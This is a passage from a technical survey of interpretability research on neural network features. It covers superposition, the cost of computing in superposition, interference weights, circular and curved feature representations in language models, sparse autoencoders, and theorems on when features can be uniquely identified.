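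m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and the same million features, 20 of them active, this comes to about 3,100 coordinates. The worst-case construction needs about 103,000 for the same tolerance and the same 1% chance of drawing unsuitable directions. The table compares how the three requirements grow for a million features, leaving out constants.

| Read-out | Must work for | Formula | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
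|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Every input | k ln(d/k) | 61 | 216 | 921 |
| One linear map | A given set of active features, with high probability | k ln d | 69 | 276 | 1,382 |
| One linear map | Every input | k² ln d | 345 | 5,526 | 138,155 |

Much of the gap between linear read-outs and sparse optimisation therefore comes from requiring success in the worst case. But the 1% in Vompa's guarantee is a probability over random directions, and a trained network has only one set of directions. The guarantee still implies a weaker result about a single set. If each choice of active features fails for at most 1% of random draws of the directions, then at least 90% of the draws fail on at most 10% of the choices.

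A more serious problem is that training does not place directions at random. In the previous section's word model, for example, words that often occur together have similar directions, so their interference adds up instead of cancelling. This helps with familiar combinations, but Vompa suggests that compositional reasoning may also require reading unusual ones, such as "Christmas in July". The paper's simulations mostly use random directions too, so they test the formula but not whether language models meet its assumptions.

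### Read-outs the network could apply

One argument is that an interpreter should use only read-outs the network could apply itself. If recovering a feature takes hundreds of optimisation steps, no neuron in the next layer can pick it out directly, so recovering it shows what h contains but perhaps little about what the network does with it. On this view, the limits on linear read-outs also apply to the network.

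However, layers after the next one can also read the features. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery, which improve their estimates over several steps. Suppose a layer writes f₁ = 10 along (1, 0) and f₂ = 1 along (0.6, 0.8), so h = (10.6, 0.8). Reading f₂ along its own direction gives 7 instead of 1, because the first feature adds 6. Subtracting the first feature's estimated contribution, 10.6 × (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), and reading f₂ again gives 0.64. Further rounds approach 1. A better linear read-out would also work for two features in two dimensions, but repeated subtraction can still recover the features when they outnumber the coordinates.

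A network that worked this way could pack features more densely than one linear step can read, so a standard sparse autoencoder, which has a one-step encoder, might miss some of them. Vompa compared such an encoder with one that picks a direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 32 times. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the loss of the language model Qwen3-4B rose by 0.100 with the one-step encoder and by 0.041 with the iterative one. Another iterative encoder did slightly worse than the one-step version after 8 or 16 rounds, so iteration alone doesn't explain the gain. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that the network itself iterates, which Vompa acknowledges is still unknown.

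A network may also work without recovering each feature's value. For example, a neuron might respond to f₁ + 0.6f₂, with no later layer separating the two. Allowing only simple read-outs therefore seems right for claims about what the next layer can pick out in one step, but too strict as a test of which features the activation holds.

### Computing costs more than storing

A network must also compute new features from the stored ones, such as "French text about dogs" from "French" and "dogs". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute N new yes-or-no features from existing ones, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs, so it is "yes" only if both inputs are, and the weights determine which pairs the network combines. For sparse inputs, about log N neurons can be enough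 to store N features, but computing N new ones takes at least about √(N log N) neurons.

The proof is based on how much information the weights must hold. A simpler task in the paper is reordering the features. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so a network that can produce any of them by changing its weights needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits of weights, or about 18.5 million. If the weights are 16 bits each and form a single square matrix, the matrix must have at least 1,075 rows. Merely storing the features does not require the weights to specify one task out of so many.

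This lower bound holds for any architecture with a limited number of bits per weight, even if the network makes some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes within a factor of about √log N of the bound if only a small, fixed number of inputs are active. They report that later work found one of their techniques in toy networks trained by gradient descent.

The bound applies to networks that must be able to perform every task in a large family, so a single fixed task can be cheaper. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study the task of computing the AND of every pair among d features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so its output is

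ReLU(number of active inputs in the subset − 1)

A neuron's output is positive only if at least two inputs in its subset are active. We can read the AND of features a and b by averaging all neurons connected to both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only a is active, a neuron gives a false signal only when its subset includes another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, so the average stays near zero.

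If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log d. This number must grow as a power of d when the inputs are in superposition, because every neuron also picks up interference from features outside its subset. The paper's abstract gives a growth rate of roughly d^(2/3), while one of its theorems gives roughly √d, both ignoring logarithmic factors.

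Computation also requires more accurate read-outs than classification does. A linear probe can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it even if the gap between the two groups is tiny. Hänni and colleagues show that when the gap is that small, there may be no feedforward layer that makes the AND of two such features linearly separable. They therefore require every read-out to be within ε of the true value on every input. Small errors can still accumulate over many layers. Two ReLU neurons could round one yes-or-no feature back to 0 or 1, but a layer in superposition doesn't have two neurons for every feature. Hänni and colleagues instead construct layers that correct errors while the features stay in superposition. With these layers, a network of width m can emulate circuits about m^1.5 features wide, at any depth up to a polynomial limit.

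### Interference between weights

A researcher who can read every feature in two layers may still struggle to work out how the layers are connected. If the first layer represents feature j along the direction wⱼ, a matrix A connects the layers, and vᵢ reads out feature i in the second, then the effective weight from j to i is vᵢ·(Awⱼ). Because the directions overlap, this weight is usually nonzero even when the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the part of the weight caused by this overlap an interference weight.

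In the triangle example, the toy network's task is to copy each of the three features to its own output, so the ideal matrix of effective weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual matrix, WᵀW, has −1/2 in the six off-diagonal entries, so two thirds of the connections in this circuit are by-products of the overlap.

Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers had seen a similar pattern in a small language model, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. In that model, however, useful and interference weights can be equally large, so discarding small weights is not enough to separate them. This happens with a feature that detects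 base64 (a way of writing data as text).

The note considers two principled definitions. One compares each weight with the weight an ideal network without superposition would have, and the other measures how much the loss changes when that weight is removed. Both require far too much compute for large models, since ten million features in each layer have 10¹⁴ possible connections. Measures that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect on later features, look promising in toy models for finding the most important useful weights. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

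Sparsity helps much less with weights than with activations. If 20 features are active in each of two layers on one input, explaining that input involves at most 400 connections between the layers. Describing the whole circuit requires covering every pair of features, including pairs that are almost never active together. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which trace the computation for one input at a time.

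Interference weights contribute nothing useful, but they are real connections that affect the output, so a description of the whole circuit should include them. They may also be one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think that alignment research can probably ignore these weights, though they are not fully convinced.

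## Features that need more than one direction

In the sums from the previous sections, each feature has one numerical value and one direction. Days of the week do not fit this scheme well, because placing them in calendar order along a line puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days.

A feature can depart from the scheme of one direction per feature in three ways. Its value may consist of several numbers that vary freely within a flat subspace. For example, a layer could write a city's two map coordinates as f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. The values may instead fill only part of such a subspace, a curve or curved surface that researchers call a manifold. A layer that writes an angle θ as cos(θ)w₁ + sin(θ)w₂ produces only points on a circle. Finally, a network may use magnitude instead of direction to tell features apart. For instance, it could write the first word of a list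 as one vector and the second as a vector in the same direction but a tenth as long.

The flat case causes the least difficulty, because latitude and longitude can each count as a feature with its own direction. A circle also satisfies the linear representation formula if the features are cos(θ) and sin(θ), and a linear probe can read both exactly. But if the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, the best linear estimate of the day's number, from 0 to 6, has an R² of only 0.66. Detecting a single day is easier, as it is for the image classes on a circle in the section on superposition.

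### The circle of days

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature with several dimensions is more than a combination of simpler ones. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Its example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place name. Dog breeds that each have their own direction are an example of the second kind. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

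Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for features in a plane. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane, and is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie very close to one line. If the seven days of the week are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, the mixture index is 2/7, because no line passes close to more than two corners. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

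Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate multi-dimensional features. Rebuilding points all around a circle from two latents would require both to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE should therefore learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle, and clustering latents by cosine similarity should group them together. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and scored the resulting points. Out of 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the ones for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and do not know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

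They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

For the patching experiment, they fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activation at the day's token to that day's point on a circle. They replaced this point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this moved the prediction towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than swapping all five components and leaving the rest unchanged, perhaps because the rest still contained information about the original day. When they moved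 the point around the whole plane in Mistral, the predicted day depended mainly on the point's angle.

These results are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show how the models add two days to it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating around the circle. For "six months after August", the feedforward block at layer 18 adds 6 and 8, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the subspace holding the sum into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never named a month. Copying the sums 3 and 15 also produced different answers, although both correspond to March.

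Llama-3.1-8B has the circle of months at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the model adds, the circle is reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25. Some circles do take part in the addition, because the network stores the sum as angles with periods such as 5 and 10. These periods come from decimal numbers, not the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

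### One variable or twelve

Twelve separate yes-or-no features, one for each month, can also form a circle, as they did in Prieto and colleagues' word model. This happens because January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than it does in the same passages as August.

Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The principal components of the twelve features are then waves around the year, and the slowest pair gives month j the coordinates cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12). If the correlation falls smoothly with distance, this pair has the most variance, apart from a possible component that all months share equally, so the best linear compression into two dimensions places the months on a circle.

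Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle. A network with a ReLU read-out arranges the features in a circle when it has fewer than six coordinates, in opposite pairs when it has six to ten, and along twelve perpendicular directions when it has twelve. Irreducibility scores cannot rule out this explanation of the circles in language models, because they depend only on the shape of the point cloud, and twelve features squeezed into a plane can have the same shape as one cyclic variable.

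Prieto and colleagues call the months in this model presence-coding features, because each records whether something is there. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. They showed that value-coding can also produce geometric patterns by training a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data had no correlations between cities for the network to copy. The network still learned a map, from which linear probes could read the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing everything except the map reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only the map reduced it to 22%.

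Testing whether the circle depends on which features are active together would decide between the two accounts. If the months are twelve presence-coding features, the circle should disappear when neighbouring months no longer occur together more often than distant ones, or when the layer has room for twelve perpendicular directions. If the circle encodes one cyclic variable, it should survive both changes. Showing that the circle matches the correlations in ordinary text is not enough, because neighbouring months occur together there whichever account is true. Retraining a language model on text without this pattern would be a much better test, but it would take a lot of compute.

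If the circle of days encodes continuous time, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found shifts of this kind in Mistral 7B for phrases such as "very late on Monday". *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that clock times move the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

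Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they moved the activation equally far along a direction outside the circle, which they computed from the difference between late and early times. The model therefore seems to store the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

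When a sentence is uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stays close to the angle of one of them and moves towards the centre as the sentence becomes less certain. These sentences therefore do not fill the gaps between days either. This result does not clearly favour twelve, or here seven, presence-coding features, because two of them active at half strength would add up to a point between the two days.

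Moving an activation around the circle at constant speed in an early layer changes the output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. This also suggests seven separate states. However, much of the pattern comes from the scores of the day names themselves, and low sensitivity may not mark the activations a network normally produces. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that this circle does not represent continuous time, but they don't show whether it represents one variable or seven, because a single cyclic variable could also have only seven values.

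### Counting characters along a curve

The case for a curve is much clearer when the network has to do arithmetic with the quantity it represents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the current line's length in characters, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

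Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's activations for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions, even though a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicts the count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model predicted a line break, and deleting the subspace had a large effect only where the correct next token was a line break.

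Representing counts from 1 to 150 along a single direction would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. If neighbouring counts must be δ apart to stand out from noise, the vector for 150 must be about 150δ long, and the normalisation before each block would shrink the gaps between large counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths while separating neighbours well.

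The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts with a rotation. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying its activation and the current one by learned matrices and taking the inner product of the results. As a simplified example, suppose the model writes the current count i and the line width k as angles ci and ck on the same circle. If the head rotates the count by an extra angle cε, the inner product is

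cos(c(k − i − ε))

The inner product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the counts were represented along a single direction, the inner product would be proportional to ik and would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. Before a head applies its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best match is between equal numbers. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish all the relevant distances. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single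 linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

A dictionary of single directions splits the same curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues used one with ten million latents and found ten that respond to the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Rebuilding the activations from only these ten reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. The dictionary therefore loses little information, but it turns one rotation into many interactions between latents for different counts and widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could avoid it because they knew which variable to look for and could measure it for every token. When the variable is unknown, the latents may be the only starting point.

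### Sequences stored by magnitude

Curves still lie in subspaces that a linear map can isolate, but features coded by magnitude may not. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 possible tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation. The smallest ones learned to write a given token along the same direction at every position, with a length that depends on the position.

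Suppose the tokens A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. The sequence B, A, B is stored as (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01). The second coordinate is larger, so the first token is B. Subtracting B's vector leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the second token is A. Subtracting 0.1 times A's vector leaves (0, 0.01), so the third is B. If the two tokens are equally likely at each position, the best linear read-out of the second token has an R² of about 0.01, because the first token accounts for nearly all the variance in the stored vector.

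To test this explanation, Csordás and colleagues tried to change a stored token without affecting the others. They compared three methods: replacing a separate subspace for each position, replacing a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and adding the scaled difference between two token vectors. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Coordinates | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
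|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the networks with 64 coordinates, linear probes and ordinary non-linear probes also failed to decode the whole sequence at once. Only probes that remove one token at a time succeeded. Storing 30 tokens at nine positions along separate directions would take 270 directions, so a shortage of dimensions plausibly explains why the networks share 30 directions across positions.

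Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. If "A in second place" counts as a feature, the example contradicts only the half of the hypothesis that says features are linearly accessible. The network still writes the feature as a fixed vector, 0.1 × (1, 0) in the example, and the activation is still a sum of such vectors. Linear access fails because the vectors for different positions point the same way.

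The example is also narrow. The code suits a network that needs the tokens in order, because the network must remove the first four to reach the fifth. Networks with 512 or more coordinates learned separate subspaces. The scaled vectors probably work on these networks too, because they can reproduce that arrangement. Csordás and colleagues suspect transformers could learn similar codes, but did not test any.

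### When a dictionary meets a curve

A sparse autoencoder has to represent a curve with straight directions, and its sparsity penalty affects which directions it learns. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius one. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on the circle, but for most points two of them must be active, with values that add up to as much as 2. With seven latents, one for each day, a single latent with a value of 1 is enough. The penalty therefore favours the seven latents, even though they hide that the days belong together.

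Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild all of it. It shatters the manifold if different latents are active in different regions, with almost no overlap. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping, partly redundant latents but no small group that can rebuild the whole manifold. In tests with artificial manifolds, the outcome depended on how many latents could be active at once, and capture worked best at an intermediate number.

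They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined manifolds for concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. For each manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs mostly diluted the manifolds. Individual latents covered local patches. In the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

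A researcher who wants to recover the whole curve must therefore work out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because latents on different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. They looked instead at which latents are active together. Their method sets sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fits the model

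p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term bᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active on its own, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents favour or exclude each other once the rest are taken into account. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive values of J. If each latent covers one day, the values are strongly negative, because Monday's latent is rarely active with Tuesday's. The method therefore treats both strong attraction and strong exclusion as signs that latents belong together.

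In a test on nine latents chosen in advance, three each for colours, days and temperatures, J and a simpler measure of joint activity clearly separated the groups, while the similarity of directions did not. The test was very small, and the earlier success with GPT-2 shows that the similarity of directions is sometimes enough. Applied without labels, the method recovered known manifolds and found a new one related to measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe this kind of grouping as unreliable, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the pattern of joint activity.

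### Which claims survive

A claim that a property is present in the activations does not depend on the shape of its representation, so it still holds if that shape is a manifold. A claim of linear access can still hold too, but it must specify the exact quantity that is linearly accessible, such as the sine of the day's angle rather than the day's number.

The activations don't determine a single direction for a feature represented as a circle, because any two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describe it equally well. At best, the activations could determine the plane and how the points are arranged within it.

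Causal claims hold when researchers intervene on the whole subspace and move to a value the network produces, as in the day and character-count experiments. Steering along a straight line is riskier because the line can pass through values the network doesn't produce. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, for example, it is within 0.22 radii of the circle's centre, far from the activation for any day.

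Claims about single latents are the most likely to mislead. "Active between 35 and 55 characters" may describe a latent accurately, but it covers only one part of a longer curve. The number of latents is also a poor estimate of the number of features, since the character count alone accounts for ten latents.

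## Identifiability: whether the data single out one set of features

The guarantees for reading sparse features assume that the researcher already knows every feature's direction. With a trained network, the researcher has only the activations and must find both the directions and the values. A wrong set of directions can reconstruct the activations as well as the right one, so good reconstruction does not show that the directions are correct. A set of features is identifiable if it is the only set consistent with the activations and the stated assumptions, up to order and scale. Order and scale cannot be determined because the features can be listed in any order, and doubling a direction while halving the feature's values gives the same activations.

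### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose a layer with two coordinates holds two features as h = (f₁, f₂), and the values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both g₁ and g₂ have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so g₁ and g₂ are also two independent standard normal features. The same activations are g₁ along (0.71, 0.71) plus g₂ along (0.71, −0.71). Any other pair of perpendicular directions works too, because the activations form a round cloud, and collecting more of them does not single out one pair.

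If f₁ and f₂ are instead sparse and independent, each equal to 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise, g₁ and g₂ are still uncorrelated but far from independent, because g₁ is non-zero on all of the 18% of inputs where g₂ is non-zero. A method that looks for independent features can therefore reject the rotated pair. Independent component analysis is one such method, and a 1994 theorem guarantees that it can recover linearly mixed features if they are independent and not normally distributed. The standard version requires at least as many coordinates as features.

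### The impossibility result

If features are mixed non-linearly, knowing that they are independent is not enough to identify them from the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to find the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position, without labels. They proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps mix every factor into every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged.

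Two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, can be mixed without changing their joint distribution. One way is to convert each value to the standard normal value at the same percentile (0.975 becomes 1.96), rotate the pair and convert back. The new factors are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones. An image generator that takes the old factors can be rewritten to take the new ones and produce exactly the same images. A method that uses only the images cannot determine which generator made them, so any factors it finds will be mixtures of the factors used by at least one of the generators.

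Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right solution, and that the missing information can also come from labels, indirect supervision, or a method's built-in preference for some solutions. For activations, assuming the linear representation hypothesis supplies some of this information. The assumption rules out the map through ranks, which is nonlinear, but still allows the rotation of normally distributed features, which is linear.

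### What a network's outputs determine

A related question is how much two networks can differ internally if they behave identically. Roeder and colleagues answered it in 2021 for models that compute probabilities from inner products, as language models do at the last step. Suppose two models with m coordinates assign the same probabilities to every word in every context. For any two words y and z, the log-odds must then agree:

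h·(u_y − u_z) = h′·(u′_y − u′_z)

where h and h′ are the two models' final activations and u and u′ their word vectors. Choose m pairs of words whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and stack these differences as the rows of two matrices L and L′. Then Lh = L′h′, so

h = L⁻¹L′h′

The matrices do not depend on the context, so one invertible linear map converts all of one model's final activations into the other's. We already know that such a map can leave the predictions unchanged if the word vectors are changed to offset it, and this result shows that no other change to the activations can.

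The outputs therefore determine which properties a linear probe can read from the final activations, but not the feature directions, because a linear map can rotate or stretch the activations. The result does not cover earlier layers, where two networks with identical outputs may have little in common.

### Uniqueness from varied combinations

Sparsity can single out one set of features when linearity alone does not. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each data vector is a sum of at most k of d directions and that any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which is also the uniqueness condition for known directions. They prove that with enough examples of every combination of k features, any set of d directions that rebuilds the data with at most k active at a time matches the original set, up to order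 and scale.

The argument is easiest for k = 1, where each activation is a multiple of a single direction in both the original description and the rival one. If two different features had the same rival direction, they would be parallel, which the condition rules out. So each feature has its own rival direction, and one example per feature is enough.

For k = 2, activations that combine French text with dogs lie in the plane spanned by those two directions. A rival set of features has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough examples, some pair must account for two of these activations that are not parallel. That pair must then span the same plane. Activations that combine French text with cooking determine a second plane in the same way. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for French. If French text occurred only with dogs, there would be no second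 plane, and the data would not determine the direction for French.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment with photographs that fits the theorem. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches to half as many numbers, then fitted a sparse dictionary to the compressed data. The dictionary looked random, but correlating its feature values with the original patches recovered the small striped patterns that a dictionary fitted to uncompressed photographs contains.

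The theorem's guarantee relies on very large samples. If the values are random, k + 1 examples of each combination of k active features are enough. That comes to 646,800 activations for 100 features with three active, and about 9 × 10¹⁰² for a million features with 20 active. These figures are not minimums, and the paper suggests they could be lowered. Still, no body of text contains more than a tiny fraction of the combinations in the second case.

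The theorem also assumes that the rival has exactly d directions, and nobody knows d for a language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a result for an unknown number of features that identifies the smallest set accounting for the data. The result still requires a limit on how many features are active at once and at least as many data points as features.

### Two features that always occur together

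Suppose every French text in a dataset is a recipe and every recipe is in French. A layer writes "French" along (1, 0) and "recipe" along (0, 1), and both have the same value f on every input, so h = (f, f). All of these descriptions rebuild the activations exactly:

- two features with value f, along (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- two features with value f, along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4)
- one feature with value 1.41f, along (0.71, 0.71)

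The reconstruction error is zero in each case, so an objective based only on reconstruction cannot distinguish the cases. A sparsity penalty can, but it favors the merged feature, which needs one latent with value 1.41f instead of two whose values add up to 2f.

Letting the two values vary independently is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose both features are always active, with values anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Then

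(f₁, f₂) = a(2, 1) + b(1, 2), with a = (2f₁ − f₂)/3 and b = (2f₂ − f₁)/3

and neither a nor b is ever negative. The activations now determine the plane but not the two directions within it. After scaling the rival directions to length one, their values add up to about 0.75(f₁ + f₂), so the penalty again prefers the wrong answer.

A French court ruling would break the tie in the first example, since the merged feature cannot rebuild (f, 0). But a dictionary with too few latents may still merge the two features if such exceptions are rare. If both features have value 1 when present, and exactly one of them is present on 0.1% of inputs, merging them adds 0.0005 to the average squared error. Merging also frees a latent for another feature. If that feature has value 1 and its own perpendicular direction, representing it lowers the error by more than 0.0005 when it is active on more than 0.05%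 of inputs.

Merging French and recipes into one feature may be correct if they also always occurred together in the network's own training data, because nothing in training would then have favored representing them separately. Merging is most likely to be a mistake when a researcher collects activations on a narrower range of text than the network learned from.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the uniqueness results to rivals of other sizes. They call the true features atomic, and their theorem has four premises:

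- Every activation is exactly a sum of fixed directions of length one, scaled by feature values that are never negative.
- At most k of the d features are active on any input.
- The directions satisfy one half of restricted isometry: weighted sums of up to 2k of them do not nearly cancel.
- For every choice of k features, the values they take when no other feature is active do not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

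The last premise, the richness condition, requires for k = 2 that the pairs of values for French and dogs do not all lie on a few lines through zero. The French recipes fail it because their values all lie on the line f₁ = f₂. Strictly, every finite set of inputs fails it when k is 2 or more, since each input's values lie on some line through zero. The condition is therefore an idealisation of having very many examples of every combination.

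A rival dictionary has d′ directions with at most k′ active, rebuilds every activation exactly and satisfies the first three premises with its own numbers. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- d′ = d and k′ = k
- k′ is less than k
- d′ is less than d and k′ is less than 2k

An efficient rival dictionary must provably be the true dictionary in a different order. Therefore, no exact description can have a smaller maximum number of active features than the true dictionary, and an exact description with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice that maximum.

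The factor of two cannot be larger in general. Suppose a layer has three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), only one of which is active at a time. A rival set can omit the third direction, but rebuilding the third feature then takes both of the others, so k′ = 2 while k = 1. The paper illustrates this with a vocabulary that has a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk. Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the compound and another meaning "no sidewalk".

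To prove this, Peng and colleagues consider which rival directions are needed to rebuild each true direction. Any group of up to 2k true directions is linearly independent, so rebuilding it takes at least as many rival directions as the group has members. If k′ is less than 2k, the richness condition also implies that any k true directions together need at most 2k − 1 rival ones. They show that these two facts are enough to match every true direction with a different rival direction, so the rival set cannot be smaller than the true one. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and they provide proofs checked by the Lean proof assistant.

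The theorem does not rule out alternative dictionaries with more active features and at least as many directions. A researcher who does not know d or k cannot tell whether a fitted dictionary is of this kind.

### From exact dictionaries to fitted ones

A second theorem in the paper, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that have too few latents for all the features and are only approximately optimal. It assumes that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, that its k is correct, and that for every pair of features, each is sometimes active without the other. Under these assumptions, a dictionary with n latents approximately recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the n most common.

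This guarantee can be very weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the guarantee covers on the order of n^(1 − 1/α) features, where n is the number of latents. Ignoring the constant factor, it covers about 100 features for 10,000 latents when α = 2, and about two when α = 1.1. In the paper's simulations, dictionaries recover a much larger share of the features.

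Features in a hierarchy violate the assumption that each can occur without the other, since a text about dogs is always about pets. In this case, the directions are no longer unique. If "pet" has the direction w₁ and value f₁, and "dog" has w₂ and f₂, then for any positive λ

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = (f₁ + λf₂)w₁ + f₂(w₂ − λw₁)

Both sides use two features with nonnegative values, and the new features are active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. The data can therefore determine when each feature is active without determining the direction for "dog".

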